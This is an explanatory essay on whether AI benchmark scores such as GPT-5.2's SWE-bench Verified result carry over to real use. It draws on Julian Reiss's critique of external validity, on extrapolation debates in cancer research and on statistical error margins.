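# External validity of AI benchmark results: do test scores carry over to real use?

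## What a benchmark score measures and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies consult them before buying, and regulators consult them when judging what a system can do. Most of these readers mainly want to know how the system will perform in a target setting, meaning the users, tasks, software and institution it will work with. A result has external validity when it also holds in specified settings other than the one where it was found.

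OpenAI made a typical inference of this kind when it released its language model GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported large gains on tests of interest to corporate customers. OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, gave a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project with the project's code at the time. The model edits the code, and automatic tests that it does not see check whether the change works. The announcement said that, in everyday professional use, this score translates into a model that debugs live code more reliably and can "ship fixes end-to-end with less manual intervention".

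The 80% supports that sentence only if five assumptions hold. The model must solve new tasks from the same Python projects at roughly the same rate. It must also handle private code that differs from those projects and may be badly documented or written in Java. Changes that pass the tests must be ones a reviewer would accept. The model must work about as well with the prompts and tools engineers really use as it did in OpenAI's own set-up. Finally, engineers must end up doing less work, which the test didn't measure because no engineer took part. Any of these assumptions could fail while the others held, and the usual benchmark statistics help check only the first.

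### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into a task, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Its simplest example is MNIST, where the task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image and the metric is the share of evaluation images a system gets right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers treat the problem as solved. SWE-bench Verified has the same parts, except that developers do not train on a matching training portion. Language models instead learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders rarely know what those collections contain.

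The choice of metric can matter more than it seems to. In ImageNet, an influential image-recognition contest of the 2010s, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if the official label was among a system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled as a miniature schnauzer. A system gets full marks for guessing the right breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but nothing for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. Yet all five guesses in the second set would be reasonable for a dog sitting in a street.

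The leaderboard reflects the original purpose of benchmarks, which was to compare methods. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent decades funding AI research that promised a great deal, and it wanted to see whether anyone was making progress. It began to set concrete problems with public training data and to score every team on data that the teams had not seen. One such test, in 1987, showed that the AI methods of the day could not beat plain statistical techniques at turning speech into text, and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that result helped to bring on a long slump in AI funding. A funder comparing methods only needs the better method to get the better score. DARPA's tests did not establish whether the score also predicts performance in real use.

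### From test items to new items

Scoring a system on data kept out of its training is called the holdout method. Its logic is that of an opinion poll: the average error on a sample estimates the average error in the population behind the sample. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a test item, $y_i$ for its correct answer, $n$ for the number of items and $\ell$ for the metric, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *empirical error* is the average over the test items:

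$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

For GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified it was 0.20. (A programming task has many correct answers, so there the automatic tests do the job of $y_i$.) The *expected error* is the average over the whole distribution from which the items came:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(f(X),Y)\big)$$

Researchers estimate the expected error from the empirical error because they cannot observe it directly. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough items.

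Of the conditions, the model's independence from the test data is the hardest for language models to meet. Test-data contamination means that test items or their answers have entered a model's training data, so the model may recall a solution instead of working it out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave contamination as one of its two reasons (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). Independence can also be lost more slowly when developers tune successive systems against the same public test set, because their choices come to depend on its peculiarities. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this need not ruin the estimate, though the guaranteed margin of error can become much wider.

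No one can check directly that a benchmark's items come from one distribution. The assumption serves more as a rule for collecting data and a limit on what the score estimates. For example, OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by screening an older set to remove tasks that were impossible as written. The score therefore applies to something like "requests to certain Python projects that survive this screening", which is not a random sample of programming work.

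The number of items is where arithmetic helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

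and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 80% on 500 items is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

That range applies to new items from the same source and to nothing else. The only inputs are $p$ and $n$; Java, private code and impatient reviewers do not enter the calculation. With 50,000 items from the same source the margin would shrink to about a third of a point, and a company with different code would be no better informed. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a set of reporting guidelines for scientific research that uses machine learning, warn of exactly this: more data from an unrepresentative source narrows the interval without reducing the bias. (Reweighting the test items to resemble the target can help, under conditions that need their own argument.)

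Even for new items from the same source, a margin of 3.5 points may be too narrow. The formula assumes independent questions, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only a dozen projects, and a model that does well on one project's code will tend to solve many of its tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such clusters can make standard errors more than three times as large. That factor may not apply here, but if it did, the margin would be over 10 points.

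Comparisons between models need the same care. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 390, with 30 tasks solved only by A and 20 only by B. A's 2-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the data do not rule out that the models are equally good. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for these calculations, states that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items, and that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

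### Internal, external and construct validity

The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957. Internal validity was the question whether the experimental stimulus made a significant difference in the specific instance studied. External validity was the question "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?" The philosopher Julian Reiss, who gives both definitions in *Against external validity* (2018), thinks the distinction encourages bad reasoning about evidence. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) divided the "variables" into treatment variables and measurement variables. They called internal validity the minimum without which no experiment can be interpreted, and the question of external validity "never completely answerable".

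Campbell and Stanley were writing about research on teaching, where someone tries a new method on a class and looks for an effect. A single benchmark score is not an effect, so the nearest equivalent is a comparison of two models on the same tasks, with the change of model as the treatment. The comparison has internal validity if the models themselves produced the difference in scores. It lacks internal validity if one model had already seen the solutions, or if its developers allowed it more attempts or better tools. More loosely, a study is internally valid when its conclusion is correct for the case studied.

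Campbell's list also applies to external validity, where it is more precise than talk of "the real world". For SWE-bench Verified, other populations would be other codebases and other engineers, and another setting might be a bank with strict review rules. The treatment variables include the model version, the prompt and the software around the model. A different measurement variable would be a reviewer's approval instead of a passed test. A result might hold under some of these changes and not others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark has external validity until someone names the setting.

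Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of the ability, as SWE-bench Verified leaves out deciding what to build, or something unrelated to the ability can raise or lower the score. Contamination raises it. Faulty tests, the other reason OpenAI gave for dropping the benchmark, lower it. An audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 failed 100 tasks, and an unknown share of those failures may have been working solutions.

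A test can have external validity without construct validity, or the reverse, although the two are easily confused. A poor test of "reasoning" might still predict quite well which model will handle customer complaints best, because both depend on how well a model reads. At a firm where code review causes all the delays, an excellent test of programming skill might predict little about output.

All of these terms describe inferences. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a chapter of a standard textbook on experiments, defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore shorthand at best, since the same 80% score can support a conclusion about Python bug reports but not one about software jobs. Freiesleben and Zezulka start from a similar view and arrange the inferences in a chain from the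 score to a decision.

### Scores, rankings and training methods

People who ask whether benchmark results "carry over" may be asking about different results. One is the absolute score, such as a system succeeding 80% of the time. Another is the ranking of one system above another. A third is the finding that one training method is better than others, in which case other people could build better systems by adopting it.

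Absolute scores carry over poorly, even between similar tests. According to its announcement, GPT-5.2 scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified but 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same general kind that uses four programming languages and is meant to be harder and more resistant to contamination. A manager cannot use either figure to estimate what share of the firm's bug reports the model will fix. Scores can also drop sharply when nobody has tried to make the test harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by following the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images.

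The order of the models stayed the same, however, as is common in image recognition. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that rankings, not the scores themselves, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A stable ranking helps buyers choose among models once they have decided to use one, but it does not help a hospital or a bank decide whether the top-ranked model is good enough to use.

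Rankings are not always stable either. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted American teenagers' life outcomes, including their school grades. All the models did poorly, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when the organizers redrew the evaluation data at random, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. Hardt sees further problems with ranking language models. A weaker model can outrank a stronger one because its training data contained more material resembling the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

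Claims about training methods need to be assessed separately from claims about trained models. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a *learned model*, the finished function that comes out of training, from a *learning algorithm*, the procedure that produces it. One of their examples is a model that forecasts weekly influenza cases in a city. Its developers hoped that medical centres would use that specific model, so it matters whether the model forecasts as well in other years. Their other example is an algorithm for assigning refugees to places of settlement, which raised predicted employment by roughly 40% to 70% in past data from the United States and Switzerland. Its developers recommended the approach rather than the specific model they had trained, so it matters whether the approach would work about as well in other periods. An influenza model can become less accurate within a few seasons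 even if the procedure behind it remains sound, and the same procedure can then be used to retrain it.

This distinction affects how reassuring ImageNet's record should be. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained six well-known designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new images, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet and showed similar gains. That is strong evidence about learning algorithms, but the study didn't test whether a model trained on ImageNet would recognize the images in ImageNot. A buyer of a language model, like the medical centre with the influenza forecast, mostly relies on a finished model that someone else trained.

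Comparing methods is harder for language models because companies train them on different and largely undisclosed data. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but a customer who uses a model as sold gets the version without that training.

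## Julian Reiss's argument against external validity

Julian Reiss circulated *Against external validity* as a working paper at Durham University in 2017, and the journal *Synthese* published it in its 2019 volume. Most of its examples come from cancer research, where scientists want to know whether a substance harms people but often have better data on rats. Despite the paper's title, Reiss accepts that some results carry over from one case to another. For example, Reiss generalizes about parachutes to patients of all kinds, and thinks that the beheadings of the French Revolution showed what beheading does to other mammals and to birds.

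Reiss argues that thinking about causal claims in terms of internal and external validity "encourages bad evidential reasoning", because it suggests that researchers must establish a claim about an experimental stand-in before they can establish the matching claim about the target. Reiss thinks this is false. Researchers can find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people without first settling whether it does so in rats. When rat data do help, they can help in ways that don't require rats to be like people.

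### Two steps and a circle

Reiss criticizes a two-step form of reasoning. Researchers first examine a study system, such as a colony of rats or the patients in a trial, and conclude that C causes E there. They then infer that C also causes E in the target system. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this second step extrapolation, and it is the subject of his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

Whether an inference from rats to humans works depends on what makes the causal claim true. Aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, is toxic to humans because of how the human body processes it. A difference in fur therefore doesn't affect the inference, but a difference in digestion could make it fail. Reiss calls a difference "important" if it affects the features responsible for the causal relation.

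Researchers have to learn something about the target to find out whether there are important differences, but the knowledge that would justify the extrapolation may be enough to answer their question without it. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. In an example from *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019), X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step Z. To make sure that the same mechanism operates in population B, a researcher might check that X changes Z in B and that Z changes Y in B. But knowing both is enough to conclude that X affects Y in B, so the study of A is no longer needed.

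Reiss describes the circle more loosely, as the problem researchers face when the stand-in and the target differ in important ways and they cannot study both in the same way. Reiss also says that researchers can usually study the target at least to some extent. They usually study the stand-in instead because they expect to learn more that way, and the rest of the argument is about whether that expectation is reasonable.

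### Five proposed solutions

The least demanding proposal, *simple induction*, is to assume that a result carries over unless someone gives a compelling reason why it should not. This works for parachutes, where the effect is so large that it outweighs any differences in how easily people's bones break. In most cases, though, there are some reasons for doubt but no compelling ones. For example, species vary a great deal in what poisons them, so a positive result in one animal may or may not carry over to humans. Because the rule counts only compelling reasons, it allows many bad inferences. But if any reason for doubt could block an inference, the rule would allow none, since two systems always differ somehow.

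Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, treats extrapolation as reasoning by analogy. For example, if humans and laboratory animals have the same symptoms, and factor X causes them in the animals, then X probably causes them in humans too. In 2005 Guala required the two systems to be similar "in all relevant respects". Reiss objects that animals never meet this requirement, so extrapolating from them would never be justified. Guala later required similarity only in the respects that are relevant according to current background knowledge. If a drug is known to work less well with age, researchers can compare the ages of people in the trial and in the target population, then adjust the effect they expect. Reiss worries that such factors may interact in ways that no general formula captures, and that estimating the weight of each factor takes many expensive experiments.

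Steel's own method, *comparative process tracing*, is meant to escape the circle. Researchers work out the mechanism in the study system and then compare it with the target only at the points where the two are likely to differ. Khosrowi sets out Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxin B1 and liver cancer. It was hard to blame aflatoxin for liver cancer in exposed people because many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same disease. In animals the poison acts through a chain of steps:

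$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

Here $C$ is exposure, $Y$ is cancer and the letters between them are stages in how the body processes the poison. Suppose that animals and humans are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and that any effect of the poison must pass through $E$. Researchers then need to compare the species only at $E$. If exposure changes $E$ in humans as it does in animals, either the earlier stages match or their differences don't matter.

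In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) explains that the method shows only that a substance promotes the disease in the target population, provided that the mechanism's pathways do not pull in opposite directions and that it runs undisrupted in at least some members. It does not show how large the effect is. Reiss objects that even this modest conclusion requires too much knowledge of mechanisms, since biologists often accept a causal claim long before anyone understands the mechanism. For the social sciences, he called the attempt to gain sufficiently robust knowledge of mechanisms "quite hopeless" in the 2017 version and "severely compromised" in the published one. It is also doubtful that the aflatoxin case escapes the circle, because someone who has shown that exposure changes $E$ in humans, and who knows that $E$ leads to cancer in humans, has very nearly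 shown that exposure causes cancer in humans.

Another approach is to change the target until it resembles the experiment, which Reiss calls *external validity by engineering*. In the early 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission wanted to auction broadcasting licences under rules so complicated that theorists couldn't predict how bidders would behave. Experimenters tested sets of rules in the laboratory, and the commission ran the real auction in 1994 under the rules that had worked best. According to Russo, the results matched expectations. Reiss accepts the example but points out that the approach helps only people who are designing a new institution and can make it closely resemble the laboratory, and that it can't be used to learn how an existing system works.

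*Field experiments* are a compromise in which researchers keep some control but study people in their usual surroundings. A laboratory can distort behaviour because people know they are being watched, while a purely observational study can mislead because people choose their own treatment. Reiss argues that a field experiment is not necessarily safer than either, because a little of both distortions may be worse than a lot of one. He adds that if the distortions interact, a series of increasingly realistic experiments need not converge on the truth about the target.

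Reiss says that researchers may use these strategies with caution where they work. More fundamentally, he questions why anyone would approach the problem this way.

### Experimentalism

Reiss sees only one sensible reason to begin with rats when the question is whether C causes E in people. Researchers think they can learn about rats more reliably because they can experiment on them. This reasoning rests on a view Reiss calls *experimentalism*, which treats the randomized experiment as the gold standard for finding causes. Conservative experimentalists trust only randomized experiments, while liberal ones rank other methods by how closely they imitate one.

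Reiss turns the decision to extrapolate into a small calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the best direct study of the target gives to the hypothesis about the target. Let $q$ be the probability that an experiment gives to the matching hypothesis about the study system, and $r$ the reliability of the inference from one to the other. An experimentalist should then extrapolate only if

$$rq>p$$

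With $p=0.7$ and a generous $r=0.85$, the experiment has to reach $q\approx 0.82$ before the detour is worthwhile. Extrapolation adds its own error to the experiment's, so both steps have to be quite reliable.

The formula is a rather uncharitable reconstruction of how an experimentalist ought to think. It ignores the possibility that a substance harmless to rats still harms people. More seriously, it makes researchers choose between two studies when it would be sensible to use both. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, the human study alone would raise it to 70%, and the animal study alone would raise it to 60%. Under the formula, the researcher would ignore the animal study. Yet if the errors of the two studies are independent, the odds multiply to $\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{3}{2}=3.5$, which is a probability of about 78%. An extrapolation can therefore fail Reiss's test and still be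 worth making. Reiss could accept this, because the positive half of the paper also recommends combining different kinds of evidence.

Reiss's main charge is that experimentalism is a form of *foundationalism*. Foundationalists divide beliefs into basic ones, which need no support from other beliefs, and the rest, which they derive from the basic ones. Experimentalists treat the results of randomized experiments as basic and derive all other beliefs from them by extrapolation. Reiss argues that both parts of this structure fail.

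Reiss argues that trial results are not basic beliefs, because trusting them depends on other beliefs. On a popular theory of causation, which he notes is contested, C causes E if E would change under an ideal intervention on C. Such an intervention overrides all other causes of C, affects E only through C, and has no connection with E's other causes. A perfect randomized trial would meet these conditions, but real trials do not. With a limited number of patients, the groups can differ by chance. Patients may guess which treatment they are getting because it works, or share it with people in the other group, and those who drop out may be the sickest. To trust a result, researchers have to argue that none of this distorted it, and that argument rests on other beliefs about the particular trial. Liberal experimentalists must also explain which departures from the ideal matter.

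Reiss's objections to the five strategies are meant to show how poorly anyone understands the step from basic beliefs to others. He sums up by adapting Milton Friedman's remark about freedom and equality to say that researchers who put certainty before relevance will get neither.

The point about real trials seems right, but it is less clear how many people hold the view it criticizes. Careful trialists report how well the groups matched and who dropped out, which would be odd if they thought randomization needed no further justification. People can also have reasons to extrapolate that don't depend on favoring experiments, though Reiss says it is "difficult to see the motivation" for external-validity reasoning without experimentalism. For example, a doctor who wants to know the effects of a treatment that nobody in the region has yet received must rely on evidence from elsewhere, which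 could be a hospital's ordinary records.

### Starting from the target

Reiss instead starts with a hypothesis about the target, such as "vinyl chloride causes cancer of the liver in humans", and asks what evidence would establish it. His theory is a form of *contextualism*, in which the evidence a hypothesis needs depends on what researchers already know, how they plan to use the answer and how much is at stake. On this view, no method is trustworthy in itself, and researchers may take a published result as given until they have a reason to dispute it.

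The theory separates support from warrant. *Support* is any information relevant to the hypothesis, such as a fingerprint on a weapon in a murder case. *Warrant* is how far the whole body of evidence justifies the hypothesis. It has four degrees (weak, moderate, strong and proof) and rises with the number and importance of the rival explanations that researchers have ruled out.

Direct support for a hypothesis consists of patterns in the data that we should expect if it is true. If smoking causes lung cancer, smokers should get the disease more often. But that correlation could have other explanations, and indirect support consists of patterns that are incompatible with those explanations. In the 1950s, one rival explanation was that doctors had misdiagnosed other diseases as lung cancer. Alexander Gilliam calculated in a 1955 study that, for this to be true, the rate of error would have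 to be about ten times as high for men as for women, and for older people as for younger ones. Nobody had reason to believe in errors that large and systematic, so researchers could drop the explanation.

Randomization has no special status in this scheme. It is only one way to rule out the explanation that people prone to a disease choose the exposure. Reiss argues that this explanation can be ruled out for smoking without assigning anyone to smoke. A tendency to develop lung cancer would most likely be genetic, he argues, and genes account for far too little of the risk of cancer to explain the enormous difference in risk between heavy smokers and non-smokers.

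Cancer assessors work in much this way. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts who judge whether substances and exposures can cause cancer in humans. Under the current rules (IARC 2019), the experts should consider whether chance, bias or confounding could explain an association, but should not turn these considerations into a formal checklist. In rare instances, a series of case reports can be compelling by itself if the risk is high enough and the exposure is unusual, as with plants that contain aristolochic acid.

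People in the field have also made the mistake that Reiss describes, by insisting on a result in the study system before they would accept one about the target. IARC, in an account of how its rules developed, recalls an early standard for occupational cancers that required reproducing the tumours in animals as the ultimate proof that a chemical was responsible. This requirement later became a hurdle to recognizing tobacco smoking as a cancer hazard.

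### What animal studies can still do

Reiss still sees several uses for study systems. They can suggest a hypothesis, as when evidence that mustard gas causes cancer in animals came before any evidence in humans. Such a result gives researchers a reason to study humans, but it does not support the hypothesis. Known human carcinogens can also serve as stand-ins for related chemicals. For example, polybrominated biphenyls closely resemble polychlorinated biphenyls, which cause cancer, and chemicals with similar structures tend to act through the same mechanisms. Reiss does not count this inference as extrapolation because it goes from one substance to another within the same species.

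The most persuasive example is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The hypothesis that it causes cancer in humans is vague and hard to test, because liver cancer alone has many causes, among them alcohol, hepatitis, obesity and aflatoxin. In experiments, mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. Doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the gas. It is so rare in humans that hardly anything else could explain its association with the exposure. The animal experiments made the hypothesis more specific, and the human data then tested it. Nobody had to show that rat livers were a good model of human livers, because if they had been a bad one, the tumours would not have turned up in people.

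For Reiss, animal studies can also provide *direct support*, but this requires a *bridge principle*, which is background knowledge that makes a result in the study system relevant to the target. He takes his from the earlier rules, IARC's *Preamble* (2015), in wording that dates from 2006. It says that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a new substance causes cancer in humans, we should therefore expect it to cause cancer in some animal too. A positive animal test fits that expectation, so it supports the hypothesis whether or not the animal is a good model. Reiss adds that such support does not provide even weak warrant on its own.

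### Testing the bridge principle

The bridge principle looks like an extrapolation itself. It applies a regularity among tested, known carcinogens to a substance that is not yet classified. Reiss criticizes the inference from rats to people, but this inference from some substances to another can fail for the same reason. Known carcinogens are not a random sample of all carcinogens. Scientists found some of them by following up animal results, and a substance that harmed people but no laboratory species would be harder to notice.

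Reiss could answer that all reasoning needs background knowledge, and that researchers may rely on this regularity until someone gives a reason to doubt it. This answer is fair, but it is close to simple induction, which Reiss rejected as either empty or unreliable, depending on how strong a reason for doubt has to be.

A more serious problem is the direction of the principle. It says how often human carcinogens test positive in animals, but a regulator with a positive test needs to know how often substances that test positive are human carcinogens. That also depends on how many harmless substances test positive, which the principle leaves open. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the substances under study cause cancer in humans, that all of these test positive in some species, and that half of the harmless ones do too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a substance with a positive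 test ($+$) is a human carcinogen ($H$) is

$$P(H\mid +)=\frac{1\times 0.1}{1\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 0.18$$

Among 1,000 substances, 550 would test positive, and only 100 of those would be human carcinogens. If just 10% of harmless substances tested positive, the probability that a substance with a positive result is a human carcinogen would be 53%. If all harmless substances tested positive, that probability would stay at 10% and the test would be worthless. The bridge principle is equally true in all three cases. Taken at face value, it makes a negative result more informative than a positive one, since a substance that caused no cancer in any species would be unlike every known human carcinogen tested so far.

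Reiss rejects the account of evidence behind this calculation. For a Bayesian, information supports a hypothesis exactly when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Reiss thinks this confuses support with warrant, because gathering relevant information and deciding what to believe are different activities. The low probability of 18% therefore doesn't count against his view, since he never said that a positive animal test justifies belief. Bayesians give such evidence more weight. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter, for example, analyse how analogies might confirm hypotheses that researchers cannot test directly for practical or moral reasons.

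But the false-positive rate matters on Reiss's account too. If almost every chemical caused tumours in some species at a high enough dose, a positive test would still count as direct support for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts it. The frequency of such tumours would then be a rival explanation of the result, and researchers would have to rule it out before the hypothesis gained any warrant. To do so, they would need to know how well animal results track human ones, which is very close to the question about external validity that the bridge principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

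IARC also addresses this question. In its 2006 rules, right after the sentence that Reiss quotes, it concedes that the regularity can't establish that all animal carcinogens harm humans. But it calls it biologically plausible that these substances are hazardous to people, and tells its experts to treat them as a hazard "in the absence of additional scientific information". This is simple induction with an exception for contrary evidence, such as evidence that the cancer arises through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. Steel recommends this sort of comparison between mechanisms.

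The 2019 rules keep this structure. Schubauer-Berigan's summary, *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (2019), shows that sufficient evidence in animals is enough to class a substance as "possibly carcinogenic", but strong evidence of a mechanism absent in humans moves it to "not classifiable". Animal evidence can also help place a substance in Group 1, IARC's highest category. The Cancer Atlas' *Risk Factors* counts 129 agents in that group, some of which are there because of sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that exposed people show the biological changes typical of carcinogens.

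Reiss anticipates part of this. In the paper's conclusion, he grants that animal evidence can contribute to warrant in IARC's system, though he found that it very rarely led to upgrades, and he says that this would take stronger bridge principles. With better principles, some of the five strategies might fit within the new theory. This is a large concession. It does not undermine the claim about where to begin, but it makes the proposal to do without external validity look most convincing for cases like vinyl chloride, where plenty of human data are available for testing.

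### Replies and rival accounts

The paper has few direct replies. PhilArchive lists 18 works that cite it and, judging by their titles, none is a direct reply. Several philosophers have nonetheless defended positions that amount to an answer.

Steel and Guala wrote their main works before Reiss's paper and disagreed with each other. Guala held that the claim that a result extrapolates is always a further empirical hypothesis. Steel objected that this gives no way out of the circle, because it does not specify where researchers should compare the mechanisms. Russo reports that Steel later conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of analogy, which brings his view close to Guala's. Both can reply to Reiss that partial knowledge of the target is often enough. Guala's later view, that background knowledge determines which similarities matter, is closer to Reiss's contextualism than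 Reiss's criticism of it suggests.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher who has long criticized excessive faith in trials, agrees with Reiss that the conclusion about the target determines what evidence is needed. Unlike Reiss, she gives the trial result a definite role in justifying that conclusion. In her account, a prediction that a policy will work in a new place should take the form of a valid argument. The trial result is one premise, and the others state what the two places must have in common, including the supporting factors without which the policy would have no effect.

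The most damaging difficulty for Reiss comes from a distinction Khosrowi draws, though not in reply to this paper, between two kinds of extrapolation. In *attributive* extrapolation, the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred in the target, and researchers want to know whether one produced the other. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither has occurred, and researchers want to know what would happen. Nearly all of Reiss's cancer examples are attributive. In one, people had inhaled vinyl chloride, some had angiosarcoma, and there were human data to examine.

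Khosrowi's example of a prediction is a programme that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets. It has reduced malaria in one population, and officials wonder whether it would do so in another where nobody has handed out nets. People there might use them for fishing, and there are no records of whether recipients hang them up. Officials could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Both steps fit Reiss's advice to start from the target and rule out the ways the hypothesis could be false. But the main reason to expect less malaria is still the programme's effect in the first population. When the effect has not happened yet in the target, Reiss's method can improve an extrapolation but does not seem able to replace it.

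In a later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) argues that a good extrapolation must reach the kind of conclusion wanted, justify it adequately, get it right, and keep the original study relevant. The last condition replaces Steel's circle with what Khosrowi calls the *extrapolator's bind*, which is a matter of degree, since evidence about the target may make the original study almost, but not entirely, redundant. For instance, weak observational evidence from the target might already point to a benefit. A strong experiment elsewhere, together with evidence that the two populations are alike, would then add confidence without changing the conclusion. Combining evidence in this way also answers the calculation with $p$, $q$ and $r$, which treats direct study and extrapolation as competitors. The bind still constrains ambitious methods, including the formal ones that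 adjust an effect for differences between populations, because more precise predictions require researchers to know more about the target beforehand.

In *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021) agree with Reiss that talk of internal and external validity misleads people, but they blame the habit of treating the two terms as a complete pair. Campbell and his colleagues eventually distinguished four kinds of validity, including construct validity, and meant their lists of threats to help researchers design studies. When people leave out the other two kinds, each experiment seems to support exactly one inference, and the only remaining question seems to be how widely that inference applies. But two scientists can accept the same data and draw different conclusions because they disagree about what the treatment or the measurement represents.

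Jiménez-Buedo and Russo propose restoring the missing distinctions, whereas Reiss would do without external validity as far as possible. They also quote a passage in which Shadish, Cook and Campbell deny that a randomized experiment guarantees a valid causal inference, which makes Campbell's tradition look less foundationalist than Reiss suggests. But in the same textbook, Shadish, Cook and Campbell speak loosely of valid experiments "for convenience", and Jiménez-Buedo and Russo think this looseness has done harm.

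Reiss has continued to work on extrapolation. In the year the paper appeared in *Synthese*, Gerdien van Eersel, Reiss and Gabriela Koppenol-Gonzalez published a method for extrapolating experimental results by analogy. It uses a statistical technique to sort the participants in an experiment into hidden groups that respond differently to the treatment, so that researchers can reason from those groups to the target population. Researchers still have to find out whether the target population divides into the same groups.

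## What the argument implies for AI benchmark scores

Reiss's paper is about causal claims, mostly in medicine, and does not mention AI, so applying its argument to benchmarks goes beyond anything Reiss defends there. The argument seems relevant because people often reason from benchmarks in the two steps that Reiss criticizes. For example, they first establish that a model scores 80% on a test, then ask whether the result carries over to a bank or a hospital.

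Reversing the order means first writing down the claim about use, in the form "system S, used by these people for this task, achieves this result". A software company might claim that a certain coding model, running in its own editor, will let its forty payments engineers fix bugs in a third less time without more faulty changes reaching customers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers for much the same details about the users, their familiarity with AI, the task, and the surrounding organization and software. It treats a single study as evidence about one such configuration, not about AI in general.

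*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a stricter, invented example, in which an Ontario law firm wants an AI application to draft research memos. Reynolds proposes the claim that fewer than 3% of final memos will contain a substantive defect, for one type of employment-law question, with a fixed version of the application and a fixed review procedure. This replaces the claim that "legal capability transfers to practice", which is too vague to test. A sample of the firm's own memos could show that the 3% claim is false.

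Shorter repair times during a trial period would directly support the software company's claim. But the engineers might have given the model the easy bugs, or reviewers might have approved changes that they would normally send back. Randomly choosing which bugs go to the model would address the first problem, and adding a second reviewer who didn't know which changes involved the model would address the other. The company wouldn't need to know whether the model's score on SWE-bench Verified has external validity.

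### What a score can contribute

A score can still be useful in roughly the ways that Reiss thinks animal studies are, most obviously for deciding what to try. A company can't pilot fifty models, but it can use a published ranking to choose the first two or three. In Reiss's terms, the ranking suggests a hypothesis but doesn't support it.

Test results can also make a hypothesis more specific. In the vinyl chloride case, the animal experiments helped because they showed which rare tumour to look for in people. A score of 80% alone doesn't identify anything specific to look for in a pilot, but a list of failed items might show that the model tends to go wrong when a repair involves several files, and the company could then check for that.

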